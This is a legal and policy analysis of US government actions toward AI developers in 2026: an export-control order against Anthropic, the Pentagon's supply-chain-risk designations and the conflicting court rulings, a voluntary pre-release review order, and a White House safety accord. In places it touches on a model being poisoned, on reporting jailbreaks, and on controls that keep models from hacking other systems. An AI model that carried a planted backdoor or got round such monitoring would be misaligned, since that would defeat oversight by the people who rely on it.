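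The Commerce Department has written definitions for online distribution before. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, exporting certain encryption software includes causing someone to download it abroad. The department had no similar definition for using an AI model. The encryption rule concerns copies of software and does not mention access to a program that stays on its owner's computers.

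The government might also point to sanctions on Russia, which cover some cloud-based services. The Treasury Department imposed them under IEEPA, the emergency powers law, which is worded differently from the export control statute and exempts "informational materials". The Harvard essay expresses doubt that Commerce can simply apply Treasury's interpretation to a separate statute.

If access does count as releasing the model, Anthropic has another possible defence. The regulations exclude software that its owner has made widely available to the public. Fable 5 fit this exclusion poorly as long as Anthropic kept the software to itself and sold only access to it. But a government that treated access as release would have to explain why a model that was, by that definition, already released to the general public was still secret enough to control.

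### Legion's lawsuit

Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model. In *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

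Congress has limited court review of export decisions, so Legion could not rely on the usual complaint that an agency acted without good reasons or public comment. It had a better chance with the argument that Commerce lacked the power to act. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what the statute allows. The meaning of "release" also depends on Commerce's regulations, and under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) courts may defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered judgement. That would be hard to show from a letter that offered no interpretation.

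The court had little time to reach these questions. A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the requirement that the company wanted the judge to cancel. News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling since, and it is unclear whether the case is still pending. The government could argue that the case is moot, meaning there is no longer a dispute to decide. Legion could reply that a defendant usually cannot escape a ruling by voluntarily stopping something it remains free to resume, and that an order lasting 18 days will nearly always end before a court can rule on it.

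The encryption cases of the 1990s also ended without a Supreme Court ruling. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. After President Clinton moved most encryption controls from the State Department to Commerce, EFF's *Plaintiffs' First Supplemental Complaint* added the new rules to Bernstein's challenge. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Because Bernstein wanted to share his code, these cases would be most useful to a developer that wanted to publish its weights, and less useful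 to Anthropic, which keeps its model secret. Legion's claim is about receiving the model's answers, which look more like ordinary speech than code does but come from a commercial service that the government says is dangerous.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give Commerce a power much like the one Lutnick later claimed. Commerce could regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service if the secretary found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee, where it remained in August 2026.

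Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act said existing law left a gap. The sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current law did not "explicitly" cover it. Both speeches are in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the supporters were right, Commerce had no general power over remote access in June, and the order's legal basis was weak.

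The vote is evidence for the point but does not prove it. Courts give little weight to what one chamber says years later about a law that an earlier Congress passed, and legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. The debate was mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, and nobody discussed people using a chatbot. But the bill's wording is broader, and a future secretary could try to apply it to models as well as chips, and to foreign nationals of any country.

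### What the order left behind

The episode created almost no law. Lutnick withdrew his letter, which had bound only Anthropic, and Commerce did not turn it into a public rule. A future administration could still cite it as past practice. In the tariff case, three justices counted it against the government that the power it claimed had never been used that way before. A challenger to export controls on access to a model could no longer make quite the same argument, although a single order that lasted 18 days and that no court approved would carry little weight.

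The order's practical effects have outlasted its legal force. Anthropic kept the new filter and promised to give the government more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government testing. Some of this built on cooperation that predated the order. But Lutnick mentioned the company's commitments on releases when he eased the controls on 26 June, which suggests they formed part of the settlement.

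Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order on voluntary model reviews that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. McGuire said the action against Anthropic showed that the voluntary system was in effect mandatory. On the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the government had approved. Other developers that expect a letter like Anthropic's may find it easier to accept an official request than to test the law in court.

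R Street warned that the order would become a "standing policy tool" for this administration or any later one to use against a company it disliked. The Commerce Department can send such a letter in a day, and the recipient starts losing customers before a judge can hear a case. Hoefer worries that a series of these decisions could become an unwritten rule. CAISI can test what models do, but Hoefer found no published standard for which results should lead to which restrictions.

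Export controls on access to AI models would become less effective if used often. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on encryption, satellites and other technologies encouraged foreign buyers to look for other suppliers and foreign producers to develop alternatives. Customers who lost Fable 5 overnight now have a similar reason to keep a non-American model available. A letter imposing controls also works only while the developer can restrict access, so it would do little to limit the use of a model whose weights were already public.

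## Procurement law used against an American AI developer

On 3 March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. He did so twice, under two procurement statutes that define the term slightly differently. A federal judge in California ruled the first designation unlawful in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the second in September.

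Both cases involved the same company, officials and dispute, so comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment on how much a statute's wording matters. Anthropic was the first American company the government had publicly designated under laws of this kind, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

### Two limits on use

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude, the company's family of models, and had a special version called Claude Gov. The agencies' terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

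That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations that followed, in which Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

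On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it serve the military without restrictions. The company refused. On 27 February Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the two formal designations the following week, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

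### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and gives agency heads across the government a similar power.

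| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
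| What the definition protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products, and the information in them |
| Who reviewed the designation | A district judge in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review these actions |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Under either statute, the official must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

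### Why the first designation failed

Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 definition. She read the definition as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or refusing a contract term. Otherwise, Hegseth could apply the label to any company he found difficult, and the limits Congress had placed on him would have no effect.

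The Pentagon's evidence was also thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed, without contradiction from the government, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and a new version must pass the Pentagon's own tests before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

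Lin concluded that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, and that this violated the First Amendment. She pointed to Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance", and to his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which made sense only if Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and skipped steps the statute required. The government admitted that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

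Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Applying the steel seizure case, she held that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

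### How training became manipulation

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, started from the way Anthropic makes Claude. The company trains the model to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to build biological weapons. His argument about the definition has four steps:

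1. To "manipulate" something means to arrange, operate or control it skilfully. The word does not imply a bad motive.
2. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling its design and operation.
3. To "deny" means to decline to grant or allow, so a model that refuses a task denies the user that function.
4. Anthropic therefore may manipulate Claude so as to deny its function, which is what the definition covers.

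CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, explains that on this reading, whether the statute applies depends on what Anthropic does, not why it does it. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions". According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he also thought "risk" was too weak a word, since Anthropic's interference with how Claude works was a "certainty".

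To show that the danger was real, Katsas cited Claude's refusal of tasks for government users on more than one occasion and a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the case of the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic had no objection.

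### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Katsas had taken "manipulate" out of context. When a list of specific words ends in a general one, judges often read the general word as covering only things of the same kind. Because "or otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson would limit it to subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had built its restrictions openly. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk reported.

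The word "maliciously" supports her reading. If any deliberate control over a product counts as manipulation, the statute covers a supplier who adds an unwanted function with or without malice, and Congress had no reason to include the word. But the history of the two statutes supports Katsas. When Congress wrote the 2018 definition, it already had the 2010 one, and it replaced "adversary", "subvert" and "degrade" with broader terms. Judges usually assume that such changes are deliberate. Congress also added "extract data" to the list, and a supplier can extract data without malice.

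Henderson's test also misses some suppliers that the military would have strong reason to exclude. A supplier that publicly promised to switch off its software during any war it opposed, for example, would not be deceiving anyone. The text alone supports the two readings almost equally.

### What the military needs from a supplier

The government's practical case is stronger than Michael's memo. Soldiers who depend on a system need to know in advance that it will do what they ask. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" because of something Anthropic had trained into it. According to Michael, the company's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander would not want to depend on a phone call to the company during a missile attack.

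This worry is harder to dismiss with trained models, because a buyer cannot read a model's weights to find out what it will refuse, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026) makes a democratic argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

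These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but weaker reasons for a designation. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract for Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas answered that the company was "willing and able" to enforce its terms through training, so a later model might refuse. But every developer trains its models to refuse some things, and every large model is unpredictable, so the worry that a model is a black box applies equally to the suppliers that the Pentagon kept.

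Cancelling the Pentagon's own contract would not stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but a designation does. If a company that builds targeting software relies on Claude, the model's refusals could affect the military even if the military never bought Claude itself. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that the Pentagon can already deal with unsuitable subcontractors under ordinary procurement rules.

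### Remote updates and unpaid bills

The majority's reading has consequences far outside AI. The National Law Review points out that any developer who can send a software update can "manipulate" a product, and that an online service that can cut off a customer for non-payment can "deny" it. The table applies the two readings of the 2018 definition to these and other cases. Courts have ruled on only the second case.

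| What the supplier does | Katsas's reading | Henderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hides code that copies data to a foreign government | Covered | Covered |
| Openly trains a model to refuse some tasks | Covered | Not covered |
| Sends a routine update that removes a feature | Covered | Not covered |
| Sends an update that closes a security hole | Probably covered, since it changes how the product works | Not covered |
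| Cuts off an online service when the customer does not pay | Covered | Not covered, if the contract says so openly |

The fourth case is the most awkward for Katsas, because a supplier that repairs its product reduces the risk that worried Congress. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds the example of a logistics company that will not send staff into a war zone without protection. That example seems less serious, because the definition concerns information technology, not services in general.

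Katsas's reading can be defended because meeting the definition is only the first requirement for an exclusion. An official must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and nobody could plausibly find that for a security update. The two commercial examples also differ from Anthropic's case in a way that could matter to those findings. A customer can prevent a cut-off by paying the bill, but may not learn that a model will refuse a task until the model refuses.

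The defence depends on courts enforcing the later requirements strictly, and the D.C. Circuit made them easy to meet. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could simply have ended its contract without labelling it a threat. The judges replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that Anthropic's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. They also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time. If officials can reject milder measures because they are less convenient, an ordinary software company has little protection from designation beyond the official's own judgement.

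*Loper Bright* did not prevent this. As that ruling requires, Katsas interpreted the statute himself, using dictionaries. But he read it so broadly that most of the remaining questions were about national security, where the court defers to the Pentagon.

### How much the verb explains

The D.C. Circuit said that the two rulings were compatible. It thought Lin had reasonably concluded that Anthropic lacked the hostile motive implied by "adversary" and "subvert", but held that the 2018 statute required no such motive. Of the changes in wording, the verb probably mattered most. If Congress had written that "any person" may "otherwise subvert" a product, the definition could have covered an American company, but Katsas would have struggled to describe open safety training as subversion.

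The statutes' wording does not fully explain why the courts disagreed. Both statutes use the same phrase about less intrusive measures, but the courts reached different conclusions about whether Hegseth had satisfied it. They also disagreed about his motive, which had nothing to do with either definition. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had kept dealing with the company through years of such advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed.

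Some of this may come from differences in the evidence. By September the Pentagon had considered Anthropic's objections and kept the designation, and the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. Some of it probably comes from the judges. The government could not have won without the verb "manipulate," but the verb alone was not enough. If Katsas and Rao had shared Lin's view of Hegseth's motive, the second designation would have been unconstitutional whatever the word means.

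The verb mattered so much because language models were a new kind of product. With the software Congress had in mind in 2018, making a product is usually clearly different from tampering with it. A supplier writes a program to do what the customer ordered, and someone who later plants a hidden function has tampered with it. Language models have no such dividing line, because the same training that makes a model useful also determines what it will refuse. A verb that could separate tampering from manufacture in ordinary software therefore covers the whole process of making a language model, and every company that makes one.

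### The rulings in force and the request for rehearing

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of defence work. It can exclude the models from Pentagon systems and forbid contractors to use them "as part of the performance of" a defence contract. It is unclear whether that phrase covers tools such as accounting software that runs on Claude, and some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. Lin's injunction still blocks Trump's order to the rest of the government and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

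On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

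Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent makes a rehearing more likely.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's injunction in April, when it was still temporary, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief (2026). The National Law Review reported in October that nothing further had happened since she made the injunction permanent.

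The rehearing matters more than it would under most statutes because Congress sent every challenge to a section 4713 exclusion to the D.C. Circuit. Ordinarily, if one appeals court reads a law too broadly, another can disagree, and the Supreme Court often settles the conflict. No other appeals court can do so here. Even if a later defence secretary withdrew Anthropic's designation, which would take only a letter, Katsas's definition of "manipulate" could still be used against other suppliers until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changed it.

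## Voluntary agreements backed by government power

Anthropic could challenge its designation as a supply chain risk because Hegseth had signed a document that judges could review. Many of the government's other dealings with AI developers in 2026 produced no such document. Officials asked companies to submit models for testing or to hold back their release, and the companies agreed.

Whether an agreement like this is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines. In a voluntary arrangement, the company loses only the benefits of taking part. Under a licensing system, it cannot legally go ahead without permission. Informal pressure falls between the two. No law requires permission, but a company that refuses can expect officials to use some other power against it, so the request works much like a licensing requirement.

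| Arrangement | What happens to a company that declines | What the company can challenge in court |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary arrangement | It misses the benefits of taking part | Nothing, and it has no need to |
| Informal pressure | Officials may turn to another power, such as an export control | The later action, if it comes; the request itself only with evidence of a threat |
| Licence | It may not go ahead, and faces penalties if it does | The refusal, or the licensing law |

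In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had engaged in unconstitutional censorship even though it had no formal power to ban publications. The commission had sent book distributors lists of publications that it thought unsuitable for young people. Its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the listed books. The ruling protects speech, and courts have not settled how far it would protect a company releasing an AI model.

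It is harder to tell what happens to a company that declines an agreement when no company has declined one. Officials never need to carry out a threat that everyone believes, so if every company gives in, the result can look the same from outside as if they were all happy to help. The next best evidence is whether officials have a power they could use against a company that declines, and whether they have already used it on someone in a similar position.

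### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Much of the order is about protecting the government's own computers. The part on frontier models, in section 3 of Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

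1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
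4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The label depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Under the text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. The public may have to wait longer. For example, a developer that gave a model to the government on 1 September and to its partners on 1 October might not sell it to everyone until November.

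Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The disclaimer is therefore narrower than the explicit ban described in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Commerce Department did not breach the order when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer either, because Trump also stated that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

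Trump gave up little by including the disclaimer, because he cited no particular statute and, as Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without one.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

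*AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, the former AI czar. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and slow American companies down. An unnamed official said Sacks "derailed" the order without telling anyone else. Another source said only that Trump "just hates regulation".

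Twelve days later Trump signed a text that differed in two notable ways, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed text gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials to consult. The May draft was already voluntary and contained the disclaimer.

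The shorter period reduced the number of models the government might have to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. If all six had qualified and their developers had used the full period, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough staff to handle the longer queue.

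Research on how long executive policy lasts also misses changes like these, because it counts what presidents do to signed orders, usually their predecessors'. In such data, Executive Order 14409 would appear as a single order signed on 2 June and never revoked. Before then, under the same president, officials had discussed an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. That idea gave way to a 90-day review, then to nothing, and then to a 30-day review. Trump's advisers and supporters disagreed with one another. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had called for mandatory testing. When a president's own side is this divided, policy can change without an election or even a change of staff.

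### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would take part in the reviews (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Officials had until 1 August to write the framework for the reviews, and OpenAI's next major release came before the framework existed.

On 26 June OpenAI announced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Stan (2026) puts the number of partners at about 20 in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and that they had asked for a limited preview. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept useful tools from customers and from people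 defending computer networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" in a post that Adam Conner quotes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer officials' questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI set the public launch for the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The government does not appear to have published any decision, so the approval is known mainly from press reports. The approval had no legal effect, because no law had required OpenAI to wait.

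OpenAI did what officials asked, so its case offers only indirect evidence of what would have happened if it had refused, but that evidence is strong. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic the export-control letter. According to Sacks, it did so because Anthropic had refused a request. The department could have sent OpenAI a letter too. OpenAI then released its models in a way it openly disliked.

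OpenAI's staged release was probably a case of informal pressure, since Altman's post makes it fairly clear that the company would have launched more widely if officials had not intervened. But OpenAI also gave a safety reason. In its tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete attack by itself, which kept it below the company's highest danger level. OpenAI said that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and that this uncertainty was part of the reason for releasing the models in stages. The comparison with Anthropic is also imperfect, because that dispute was about a weakness in a model already on sale, not a refusal to let the government test one. It is impossible to know how much of OpenAI's cooperation came from fear of a letter and how much from a wish to stay on good terms with the government.

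### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials described it at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They also told the companies that they would not publish it. Even so, they planned a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

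Little else is known about the reviews. People familiar with the plans told Politico that they would cover only American developers' most capable products and exempt cheaper models. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman disclosed one in September, saying that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

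The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with a foreign government. The last question matters particularly to Britain, because its AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models.

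Secrecy favours the companies that officials brief, because other developers have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly in that position, and that groups on the left and right jointly called for the framework to be published.

Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a more relaxed view of the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no real standard to hide. It says the reviews mainly give the government an early look at new AI abilities, including those useful for attacking or defending networks, which it would want to keep private anyway.

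That is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but not to keep the procedure secret. Trump's order describes only the benchmark as classified. Officials could publish who may apply, how long a review lasts and what happens if the government and the developer disagree, without revealing any test questions. Outsiders currently cannot find out whether a company has declined a review or whether it suffered for doing so.

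### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

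1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

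The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might later make sense.

Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that the promises added little to what the companies were already doing. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. That would be an exception, but it seems to be a mistake, because the published wording on outsiders covers only independent assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators shortly before the accord.

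Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. There are no reports that the government has punished either company. This suggests that the accord was voluntary when the companies signed it, although it is not clear that anyone pressed Microsoft or Amazon to join.

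Leaving may be harder. On 3 December members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force met the six companies, and the White House published dates for promises that previously had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

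Two of the task force's vice chairs have other ways to hurt these companies. Emil Michael wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which disclosed its investigation of AI developers the day after the accord, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. No public evidence shows that either man has linked those powers to the accord, but a company thinking of withdrawing would be unwise to ignore them.

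The FTC could also enforce parts of the accord indirectly, through the ban on deceptive practices. A promise of "robust" controls would be hard to enforce this way because it is so vague. It would be much easier to show that a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor by 31 December.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks these meetings could be the most important part of the agreement if they let competitors discuss safety without fear of antitrust lawsuits. But a president's signature on a one-page statement does not by itself meet the conditions of section 708 of the Defense Production Act, so private plaintiffs could still sue over what competitors agree to at the meetings.

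### Is it a licensing system?

Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps amount to one. Officials decide in secret what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. They showed with Anthropic what they could do to a developer, and OpenAI gave way two weeks later. Conner works for a think tank close to the Democratic Party, but people with very different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Adam Thierer of R Street has used similar words.

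The administration responds that companies choose whether to take part, and some evidence supports this. No developer is known to have suffered for declining a review. OpenAI waited less than two weeks, and the Commerce Department took no action on other companies' models. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system that no statute authorizes.

That argument is less reassuring than it seems. A court can stop a system only if someone sues, and a company that has agreed to a request has little to sue over. A two-week delay also costs a developer with a model ready to sell far less than a year of litigation. The weak legal basis for compulsory licensing may encourage officials to rely on requests instead.

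Sacks and the industry figures he spoke for had predicted in May that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that cancelling the order would do more harm than keeping it. They conceded that a review would delay participating developers, that officials could give some companies an advantage through their choice of trusted partners, and that a voluntary scheme could become a model for a compulsory one. But they argued that even without an order, the government would seek access to powerful models through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and would probably overreach in a crisis.

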